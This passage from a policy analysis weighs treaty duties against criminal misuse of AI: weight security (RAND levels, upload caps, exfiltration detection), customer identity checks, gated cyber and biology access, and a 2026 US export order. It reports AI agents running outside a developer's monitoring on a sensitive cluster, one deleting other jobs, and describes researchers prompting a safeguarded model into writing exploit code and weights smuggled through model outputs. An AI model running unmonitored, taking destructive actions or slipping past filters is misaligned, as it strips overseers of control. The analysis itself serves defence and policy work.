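Developers' safety documents distinguish the risk of helping novices from the risk of helping experts. Under its framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and "Critical" if it could help experts create new ones. The company first applied the "High" rating to ChatGPT agent in July 2025 as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice that help. Anthropic likewise put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed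 its threshold for helping people with basic technical training.

A duty to control access would probably be easier to apply to novices than to malicious experts. There are many novices, but they have no professional reason to ask for detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a provider can refuse them without blocking much legitimate work. A malicious expert would be one person among many thousands of legitimate biologists, and would probably pass a customer check because they would have the right employer and vocabulary.

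### Terrorist use

There is very little public evidence of terrorists using AI to plan attacks, and the best-documented cases are crude. On New Year's Day 2025, a US soldier blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the model had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings. The FBI described the case mainly as a suicide, so it may not count as terrorism.

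The bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 is a better example of terrorist use, since the FBI did call it terrorism. Federal prosecutors said the attacker had looked up information about explosives in an AI chat application, which they did not name. In both cases investigators established that the attacker had used a chatbot, but not that it gave him anything a search engine would not have.

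Two cases are too few to tell whether terrorists rarely use AI or police rarely report it. They are even less useful for judging the danger of a biological attack, because such attacks could be so rare that none is recorded for decades and still be the main reason to restrict access.

### Why hosted misuse is easier to see

Providers can monitor how people use the models they host, but nobody can do this for a model that runs on a criminal's own machine. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that reviewed a year of Anthropic's threat data, notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. The firm concludes that the data probably understates what the most capable attackers do.

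Unequal detection can greatly distort the published record. Suppose 100 gangs use hosted models and another 100 use downloaded ones. If providers catch 20% of the first group and investigators identify the model in 1% of the second, the reports will contain twenty hosted cases and one downloaded case, although both routes are equally common. These percentages are invented. Because the true ones are unknown, case counts in threat reports cannot show which route is more common.

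Trends in the data are ambiguous for the same reason. Anthropic recorded an 8.6% fall in the use of its models for phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords). Mishcon de Reya takes this as a sign that attackers have moved on to more serious uses, but the attackers may equally have moved their phishing to free models, which can write persuasive enough emails.

The evidence on ARTEX partly avoids this problem, because Check Point could look inside consoles that attackers had left open to the internet. But this sample over-represents careless attackers. The FBI thinks the total number of installations, including those behind firewalls or on private networks, is significantly higher. A group that hides its console is probably also better at hiding which model it uses.

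Commercial interests also affect which cases get published. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they report, and an AI provider's threat report also advertises the provider's vigilance. This is no reason to dismiss the cases, several of which government agencies have repeated. The police are better placed to fill the gap because they can see which model was on an attacker's seized computers, or which company was hosting it, but so far they have published very little about either.

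## A duty to secure model weights

A treaty that required developers to protect their model weights would have to specify how secure the weights must be. A start-up and an intelligence agency would interpret "reasonable security" differently, and a developer whose weights were stolen or leaked could always claim to have met that standard. Several proposals therefore use the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report based largely on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry.

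### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, then listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways a thief could get at the weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar to any security team, such as stolen passwords and outdated software. Others include bribing an employee, placing a spy among the job candidates, tampering with equipment before delivery and walking into the building. One category is specific to AI and includes distillation. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, good encryption on the main server does not protect the weights if a researcher keeps a less secure copy elsewhere.

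RAND then asked the experts how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker. Each security level is the protection that should stop the corresponding class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor authentication, up-to-date software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
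| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organizations, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but not read them, approval by several people, two independent layers of defense |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Physically separate machines, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

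(A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after every other layer had failed.)

SL3 already changes how people work with a model. Under RAND's benchmark, at most 20 people can copy the weights, and each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. An elite outside team tries to break in, using real employee credentials to also test what an insider could do.

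All of this rests on expert judgment, and the experts agreed less as the levels rose. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. At the highest levels, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's priority operation. RAND warns that its benchmarks are not a compliance standard. Treaty members could adopt RAND's goals for each level, but they would have to write the detailed requirements themselves, with little expert agreement to guide them above SL3.

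### The draft standard for SL5

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants frontier developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The task force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, with several years and up to $1 billion to spend. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, specialized chips and staff vetting.

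The design centers on a "weight enclave", a small network inside a single building that holds the weights and only the software needed to use them. The enclave sits within a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave, so a thief who gets past every other defense still cannot get the weights out quickly. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the protected areas unescorted, and they must always go in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough for this without government help.

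The draft fits a treaty against criminal misuse less well than its ambition suggests. It is meant mainly for a developer that uses AI systems to do much of its research and would use its most valuable models mostly in-house. The public cannot reach anything on the SL5 network. But the models at issue here are mostly ones that companies sell access to, and RAND thought that serving customers at SL5 would require further research and new hardware.

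### What developers achieve now

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic describes its ASL-3 protections, which it designed to stop most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals and corporate spies. Among other things, the company limits outgoing data, requires a second employee to approve access to weights, and makes holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. The protections are not designed to stop state programs that target Anthropic specifically, around ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process weights.

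ASL-3 is therefore lower than RAND's SL3, despite the matching number. SL3 should stop an employee who has access to the weights. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that the company falls short even of its own standard. Outsiders can hardly settle the point, because Anthropic redacts some caveats. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on the company's next report, Anthropic lists ten security controls, withholds caveats on six of them and does not identify which six. The commentary also reports Anthropic's view that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can yet keep out a state that attacks with a chain of previously unknown flaws.

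Anthropic recommends stricter security than it achieves. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February 24, includes recommendations for the whole industry. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that these include RAND's SL4 and cover insiders, including the chief executive. The company has also set a goal of pursuing "moonshot" research projects. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these aim at unprecedented levels of security, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that two had begun by April 2026.

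So if a treaty required full SL3 today, at least one leading developer would have to strengthen its security, mainly against threats from its own staff.

### Which level a treaty against non-state misuse needs

On paper, the duty should require Security Level 3 (SL3), which RAND designed to stop crime syndicates, terrorists and insiders. SL2 would probably be enough to stop a gang of six extortionists.

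But RAND classed attackers by what they can do, and the labels are only examples. In 2024, states stood out from criminals partly because they held large stocks of zero-days, flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about. AI models can now find such flaws. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's report, expects AI to increasingly strengthen less-resourced attackers. Attackers may also start using better models. In Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026*, all but one of the misuse cases involved models weaker than the company's best, and the exception was a case of distillation.

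A gang with a good AI agent could therefore soon attack software as effectively as some states did in 2024. The agent would help less with bribing a guard or bugging a building. A treaty could therefore raise the digital requirements to SL4 first and leave the more expensive physical ones for later.

SL3 may also fail because attackers can try many times. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation against a single target. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious attempt has a 2% chance of success and that criminals make 50 independent attempts across all the companies that hold dangerous weights. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A security level that looks adequate for one company may therefore be inadequate for a treaty, which fails if criminals steal the weights from any one company.

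A model stolen by a state could also spread to others. A government that has stolen a frontier model has good reason to keep it to itself, but it could still lose control of it. Hacking tools from the US National Security Agency leaked in 2017, and the WannaCry ransomware, which RAND says infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, used one of them. The US government blames North Korea for WannaCry, so this was a leak from one state to another at least as much as to criminals. SL3 does little against theft by a state. SL4 should stop most of a state's routine operations, but not those it gives top priority.

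The argument against requiring stronger security is that the protection soon loses its value. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so even perfect security may keep an ordinary hacking capability out of criminals' hands for only a few months. That delay hardly justifies rebuilding a data center. Stronger security is easier to justify for a capability that nobody intends to publish, such as serious help with a biological weapon.

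A sensible minimum would be SL3 for every covered model, including protection against the insiders that Anthropic now leaves out, and SL4 from a fixed date for models that could help a small group kill many people. A treaty aimed at terrorists and criminals does not need SL5, and governments that want it will want it because of rivalry with other states.

### How an upload limit works

Model weights are much bigger than what hackers usually steal, such as emails or source code. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes how a developer could exploit this by limiting the total amount of data that can leave the machines holding the weights. A thief who has taken over all of those machines would still have to get the weights out within that limit.

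If the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and the hardware lets 20 gigabytes a day leave the building, stealing them would take at least 100 days. A thief moving that fast would use the whole daily allowance and leave nothing for customers, which would be hard to miss. A more careful thief who took one gigabyte a day would need 2,000 days, a figure Karvonen (2024) also reaches for a model of this size in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*.

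A hundred days is too optimistic, though, because a thief may not need the whole file. A compressed or partial copy can still work fairly well, and RAND advises developers to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth the size of the file. Stealing a copy a tenth the size would take ten days under the cap, and the developer would have to lower the cap to 2 gigabytes a day to make it take a hundred.

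The cap must also be large enough for the traffic customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates very roughly that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day, fifty times the cap in the example. Compression can reduce this, because a weaker model outside the protected area can reconstruct the strong model's answers from much shorter messages. In tests on real chatbot conversations, this method cut the text to about a tenth of its size, which would still leave about 100 gigabytes a day, five times the cap.

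A company could split this traffic among ten data centers, each sending 10 gigabytes a day, well under a cap of 20. But every site would hold the whole model, and a thief inside all ten could take a different tenth from each. The thief would have the full file in 2,000 / (10 × 20) = 10 days, before any allowance for partial copies. A treaty should therefore cap a model's total outflow across all sites, rather than the outflow of each site.

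Developers can also check whether a model's answers conceal pieces of its weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate, well-protected server that tests whether the model would plausibly have produced each answer. With one open model, less than 0.5% of the traffic could still carry stolen data. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests an alarm that a developer can check after every answer without accumulating false positives. The alarm caught crude attempts quickly but missed some very slow ones within 250 responses. Leaks that slow might delay the theft of a whole model long enough to protect it, but a small secret such as an encryption key could still get out.

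RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether limits on output work at all and how much they would hurt legitimate use. Redwood Research itself sees only about a 25% chance that a cap on output could cheaply rule out theft by anyone who doesn't get past the building's physical security, and about a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defense.

Even a perfect cap on outgoing data cannot stop an employee from carrying out a drive, or prevent distillation, which uses the answers that customers are supposed to receive. It protects small models badly, because at 20 gigabytes a day, a one-gigabyte biology model can be copied out in 72 minutes. It also doesn't stop an intruder from using the model where it is. In April 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labeling companies obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, then one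 of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks, though they never accessed the weights. And a cap only delays theft, so it is useless if nobody is watching the outgoing traffic during those hundred days.

### Why inspectors cannot count weights as they count uranium

Inspectors can detect the theft of nuclear material by bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors find 82, either 8 kilograms are missing or someone measured wrongly. The method works because stolen material is no longer in the plant.

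Counting copies of a model does not reveal theft, because a developer that holds twelve copies still has all twelve after a thief has copied one. Production records don't help either, because a single stolen file can become any number of copies, whereas a plant that made 90 kilograms of material cannot have lost more than that.

A register of copies is still worth requiring. Inspectors could compare it with what they find on the developer's machines and so discover forgotten or unauthorized copies, which are often the easiest to steal. They could not use it to detect copies that have already left those machines.

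A treaty on weights must therefore regulate how custodians guard them, as the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material does for nuclear material in storage and transport. Inspectors would check who has access to the weights, how much data has left the systems that store them, and whether the logs are complete. Hardware that proves custody of the weights could one day help with these inspections.

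Keeping complete logs is harder than it sounds. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes AI agents that ran outside the company's automated monitoring on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company learned of them only because one deleted a large number of other jobs. It believes the agent made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this. Someone copying a file there would have caused no such damage and could have gone unnoticed.

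### The elements of a clause

Put together, a treaty clause on weight security might run as follows:

1. Each state shall require protection for the weights of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and of any other model that tests show to have a listed dangerous capability. This includes unfinished, altered and partial versions.
2. The duty begins when training passes the threshold. It ends when equally capable weights are lawfully public.
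3. Custodians shall meet SL3, and SL4 from a fixed date for models that could help a small group kill many people.
4. The duty binds everyone who holds the weights, including cloud companies, outside evaluators, customers with their own copy, and governments.
5. Custodians shall report a suspected theft to their government within 72 hours and give a full account within 15 days. That government shall warn the other members.
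6. States shall fine custodians for poor protection, late reports and false statements, in proportion to worldwide revenue. They shall make it a crime to steal, buy or pass on protected weights, and shall not do so themselves.

The computing threshold comes from a framework for national law that Anthropic (2026) published in June. Anthropic would apply its rules only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. This financial test would be a mistake in a treaty against theft, because a small laboratory with a dangerous model is an easier target than a large one. The test for dangerous capabilities is meant to cover cheap biology models, and dangerous general-purpose models once better methods bring them below the computing threshold. Thiergart and colleagues let each organization decide which of its models need protection. That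 is fine for a voluntary standard, but in a treaty it would let companies exempt themselves.

Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it has been trained and tested, so the duty has to begin before the tests. RAND suggests that developers could protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. Point 2 also contains a loophole, because a developer that finds the duty burdensome could end it by publishing the weights, unless another part of the treaty governs when it may publish.

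Weights are also stored outside the developer's own buildings. Anthropic's February report lists its main models on its own service and on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and versions for the US government on Amazon's secret and top-secret clouds. A clause that named only developers would miss many of the machines a thief might target.

Anthropic's framework gives developers 15 days to report stolen weights, starting when they discover the theft or have good reason to believe it happened. That seems slow, since a thief can copy the file again within hours. An early warning gives the police at least some chance of seizing the only stolen copy, and it lets other custodians look for the same intruder. Companies should be fined for poor protection and for failing to report a theft, but not for the theft itself. A thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place,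 so a company that expected a fine for being robbed could easily ignore signs of the theft.

The clause does not cover know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, whereas its training methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. This gap would be serious in a treaty between rival states, but it matters much less against terrorists and criminals, who could not afford to train a frontier model even with perfect instructions.

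### What security costs

Large companies can afford SL3. RAND's benchmark includes a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. A company of 5,000 would need 250 people, a small expense compared with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter. A laboratory of 100 would need almost a quarter of its staff to be security specialists, so it would probably do better to keep its model with a larger custodian.

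Developers worry more about the effect on research. RAND notes that much popular software for debugging and for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, gives users full access to the weights, which SL3 allows only in an isolated room. Interpretability is partly safety research, so a strict rule would slow some safety work. RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

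The restrictions go much further at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive programming inside a weight enclave, so researchers would have to submit code for testing and approval before it could run. Enclaves in different buildings may not share a network connection, and data too large for the cap would travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training one model across several sites. They suggest that sites could exchange results once a day by physical delivery, but call the idea speculative.

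A developer that accepted such limits alone would fall behind its competitors. This is one reason the SL5 Task Force wants security that companies can prepare now and switch on later. A treaty has an advantage over voluntary standards because it would slow rivals in all member states at once.

The benefit of this spending and delay is harder to estimate, since no known criminal attack has used stolen weights. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* warns that tighter customer checks and better defenses against distillation make stolen weights relatively more attractive. A treaty that imposed customer checks but left the weights poorly guarded would therefore give criminals a stronger reason to steal them.

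## Customer checks for model access

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secure, an extortion gang can still open an account and use the model. Customer checks make this harder by requiring the company that hosts the model to establish who a user is, judge the risk, and watch for misuse. The idea comes from banking, where "know your customer" (KYC) rules are meant to keep out money launderers and terrorist financiers.

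### Checks on model users and on buyers of computing power

The term KYC also covers an older proposal to check customers who buy computing power. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify any customer that buys enough computing power to train a frontier model. A cloud company already bills by the chip-hour, so it can work out how many operations a customer has used and compare the total with a threshold. Under the proposal, it would keep records, report high-risk customers to the government, and be able to cut them off at any time. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule, under which US cloud companies would verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

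These checks catch people who train models, and Egan and Heim's scheme does not cover running finished models. A cloud company applying the checks would not notice the gang, which needs a few hundred dollars' worth of a model's answers and no chips. To reach the gang, the duty must apply to whoever hosts the model, including companies that serve open-weight models developed by others, like those that probably supplied many ARTEX users.

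### What a provider checks, step by step

The provider first checks who the customer is. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that users of certain capabilities must show a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who applies on behalf of an organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, digital IDs or employee badges. An outside company, Persona, collects and keeps the documents.

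A passport shows that the gang's applicant is a real person but not why he wants access, so the provider also asks about his purpose. OpenAI asks people who want fewer refusals on security work to describe their organization, its security skills and the defensive work they plan to do. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company first goes through a "Know Your Business" check with Persona, and OpenAI then decides whether the company is suitable. The gang's applicant will say that he tests networks for a living, so the provider can ask who his clients are.

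The answers place the user in a risk tier, which determines what they can get from the model. Checks range from none for help with a spreadsheet to a thorough one for working attack code.

Once a user has access, the provider monitors whether their activity matches the use they declared. For example, a security tester who declared two clients but probes fifty hospitals would need to explain the discrepancy.

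If the customer's explanation is bad, the provider can report him to the police or warn other providers. This is the least developed step. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised to notify the US government of significant patterns of misuse, but this is one company's voluntary promise to one government. A treaty could add a good deal here, because a gang that one provider has banned can otherwise go straight to the next.

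The last step is banning customers, which depends on the identity check in the first step. Banning an email address barely slows a gang, but a provider that has seen a customer's passport and face can ban the person.

### Managed access to biology models

The most detailed proposals concern biology models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It sorts these tools into four levels of risk and, at each level, sets different rules for who may download the whole model and who may use it on its host's computers.

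| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, with a specific project that requires it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

A model that predicts whether two proteins will bind belongs at level 1. A model that redesigns a common gene-therapy virus to evade the immune system would belong at level 3, since it probably would not work on other viruses. A model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory results belongs at level 4.

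Each phrase in the table stands for a set of checks. An identifiable, legitimate user has a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution. To accept that someone has a reason for access, the provider confirms their identity by video call or official ID and looks for signs of a scientific career, such as publications. To confirm a specific project, it asks for grant documents or calls a colleague who knows the work. Companies that make DNA to order already do more than this when a customer orders something resembling a pathogen.

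Hosted access needs lighter checks because the host can watch what people do, and even a count of a user's queries may reveal unusual activity. For downloads at levels 3 and 4, Carter and Butchello propose a license that forbids the recipient from sharing the model. They also mention protected systems on which a scientist could work with the weights but not copy them. A treaty should require such systems for level 4, because a license is weak protection for a file that could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

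Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, begin from a technical problem. Nobody can reliably tell from a new protein sequence whether it is dangerous, and comparison with known pathogens misses new designs. They would therefore judge the user more than the output, in three tiers:

1. A university, company or other research institution vouches for its own scientists, and the host decides which institutions it trusts.
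2. Software screens the model's outputs for resemblance to known hazards.
3. The host watches each user's behavior over time for anything that does not fit the declared research.

A reviewer looks into flagged output before anyone is banned. If an influenza vaccine developer generates something like a viral protein, the reviewer sees the reason and lets the work continue. The same output from someone who said they were studying mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, would prompt a closer look. A person must approve any suspension. Hosts would refuse anyone on the US government's sanctions and terrorism lists and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. They would also share a register of users and institutions that have lost access.

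Vouching by employers suits biology because a design is of little use without a laboratory, and most people with a laboratory have an employer. It also means the host doesn't have to judge a stranger's career. But it depends on the employer knowing its staff. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. His employer would have vouched for him, and requests for dangerous outputs would have fit his job.

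Feldman and colleagues say that hosts could adopt their scheme today without new laws. That would be quick, but careless hosts could ignore the scheme. University groups may also struggle to keep up such checks, so Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms that run them. A treaty could oblige states to provide these platforms.

### False alarms when a provider screens everyone

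Users of general-purpose chatbots are harder to screen, because almost all of them are innocent. Suppose that 100 million people use a model and 100 of them want its help with a serious crime. (The first number is plausible, since Anthropic said in June that it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people".) Suppose also that the provider has a very good screen, which flags 90% of the offenders and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

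The screen flags 90 offenders and about 100,000 innocent people (0.001 × 99,999,900), so only about one flagged user in 1,100 is an offender.

Automatic bans are out of the question. Human review is more practical than it sounds, since at ten minutes a case it would take about 16,700 hours, or eight people working for a year. But a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a customer's chat history often won't be able to tell a criminal from a student of computer security. If the provider repeats the screen every month, it could also get another 100,000 false alarms each time.

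A second screen would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If it confirmed 90% of the flagged offenders and only 1% of the flagged innocent people, 81 offenders and about 1,000 innocent people would remain flagged. In practice the mistakes overlap, because a request that triggers one screen tends to trigger the next.

The provider can do better by removing the dangerous capability from the general service and offering it only to people who apply. Suppose 10,000 people apply, ten of them offenders. The same screen stops nine offenders and wrongly flags about ten innocent applicants, so nearly half of the people flagged are offenders. The provider can also review every applicant properly. At five hours each, this takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working for a year, whereas reviewing 100 million users the same way would take 250,000 people.

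Results improve because the provider no longer needs to judge the 99.99 million people who never wanted the capability. The screen itself is no better than before. If all 100 offenders applied, it would stop 90, and the other ten would get the provider's strongest tool, so the provider still has to monitor the people it approves.

In the first version of the example, 90 offenders never applied and kept using the general model. Gating is effective against them only if the general model refuses to provide what the gated model does.

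A provider can also reduce the damage from false alarms by giving flags mild consequences. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A company can wrongly flag 100,000 people this way and lose only some goodwill.

### Gated access to hacking tools

Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict access to their models' strongest hacking capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to roughly 50 organizations, under a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the aim was to let defenders fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. By May 22, the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*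 (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* then announced an expansion to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first.

These are impressive results for such a small group, though the count doesn't show how many of the flaws the owners have since fixed. Limiting access to a small group also didn't keep the model entirely safe, as the episode with the data-labeling contractors showed.

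OpenAI let in more people from the start. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company added tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber program in April, giving more powerful capabilities to users who pass stricter verification. The program is now called Daybreak and has two main tiers. Blue is for most defenders and covers work such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Red is for approved organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission.

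OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models comply with requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login or linking several exploits together. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for an ordinary user and 2.0% for a user with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%, so nearly all the protection against such requests depends on who gets Red access. The test measures how often the models comply rather than how skilled they are, but refusals are mostly what stops the gang from using a strong model.

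OpenAI has since tightened access to its newest models. By late November, it was relaxing GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals only for Red customers. Customers need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber and can send requests only from internet addresses they have registered. Individuals cannot apply for Red. Anthropic has moved the other way, from one closed group toward several tiers. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards* describes three levels of access for verified security professionals, where there used to be one. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* introduces a program for vetted partners in biology.

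To get into Red, the gang would need a registered company, a named person with a genuine ID and a believable security business. It could afford these, but they would leave a trail to a real person, which gangs generally try to avoid.

### The US order of June 2026

The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with a suspicion that the public could get restricted capabilities through Fable 5. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They share one underlying model, but the company offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. If this gave the public capabilities meant only for partners, restricting access to Mythos 5 had not worked. Anthropic denies that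 it did. It says several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

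As a test of exclusion by nationality, the order failed at once, since Anthropic could not tell who was foreign and shut everybody out. An ordinary identity check would not have solved this, because a US driver's license, which Anthropic accepts, usually does not show whether the holder is a citizen. (HSF Kramer notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect nationality data.)

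Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. Applied as written, the order would have cut off the security staff of a hospital in Lyon but not an extortionist in Ohio. The order makes more sense as a measure against foreign intelligence services, and one of the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on concerns the military intelligence of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using that provision against every foreigner.

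The legal basis was also weak because export controls apply to things that leave the country or that a foreigner receives, whereas the user of a hosted model receives only answers. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. It also points to a bill in Congress that would give the Commerce Department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that letting a foreigner use Fable 5 counts as "releasing" it. States that agreed by treaty to control access to models would therefore need laws that explicitly cover hosted access.

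The government relaxed the order in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain*). This replaced a nationality test with trust in the employer, much as Feldman and colleagues propose for scientists. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would end up in the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

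Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more innocent requests during routine coding. When the dispute ended, the stricter filter applied to all users and no nationality check remained.

No court ruled on the order. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July a Commerce Department official told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to. Meanwhile, the government had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first. In August the government reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for such releases but did not publish it. Center for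 American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need permission in practice.

### Resold accounts and false identities

The most practical objection to customer checks is that criminals can evade them by buying from an illegal reseller or using someone else's identity.

Identity checks are quite a good defence against bulk resale. If each account needs its own passport and live face check, a reseller network the size of the one Anthropic found would need 20,000 willing people or as many convincing forgeries. Even if only the dangerous tier requires a passport, resellers still need a willing person or a forgery for each account with the capability their criminal customers most want.

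These checks work much less well against a gang that needs only one account. One member may have no criminal record, or the gang can pay somebody who has none. Since September 1, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that the user must have at hand. This stops someone who has bought or stolen a password, but not an approved user whom the gang pays to enter its requests.

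OpenAI forbids approved customers to resell access or pass on outside requests, but a contract will not deter criminals, so the provider has to detect violations from the traffic. A small consultancy that suddenly works around the clock on targets in twelve countries ought to stand out, but a gang that attacks one company a month may not. States could help by making it a crime to sell access that evades a required check. Many resellers need to advertise, so the police can find them more easily than the gangs that use the access.

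### Privacy

Identity checks and monitoring create stored records of customers' passports, faces and conversations. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some of Anthropic's users worried about what else the company might do with their data. Anthropic says that it does not train models on verification data and that Persona keeps the images on its own systems. But Anthropic does hand data over when the law requires it, which may matter more than these promises in a country that jails journalists.

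Identity checks are worth the risk only where the capability is dangerous enough. People who want a recipe or a cover letter should not have to show a passport, and a tiered system would not require it. For the dangerous tiers, a treaty could require providers to store identities separately from conversations and to connect the two only after a human reviewer has found a reason to. The treaty should also list the crimes that providers must report, because some governments would otherwise use a duty to report misuse to make providers report government critics.

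### Legitimate users who fail the check

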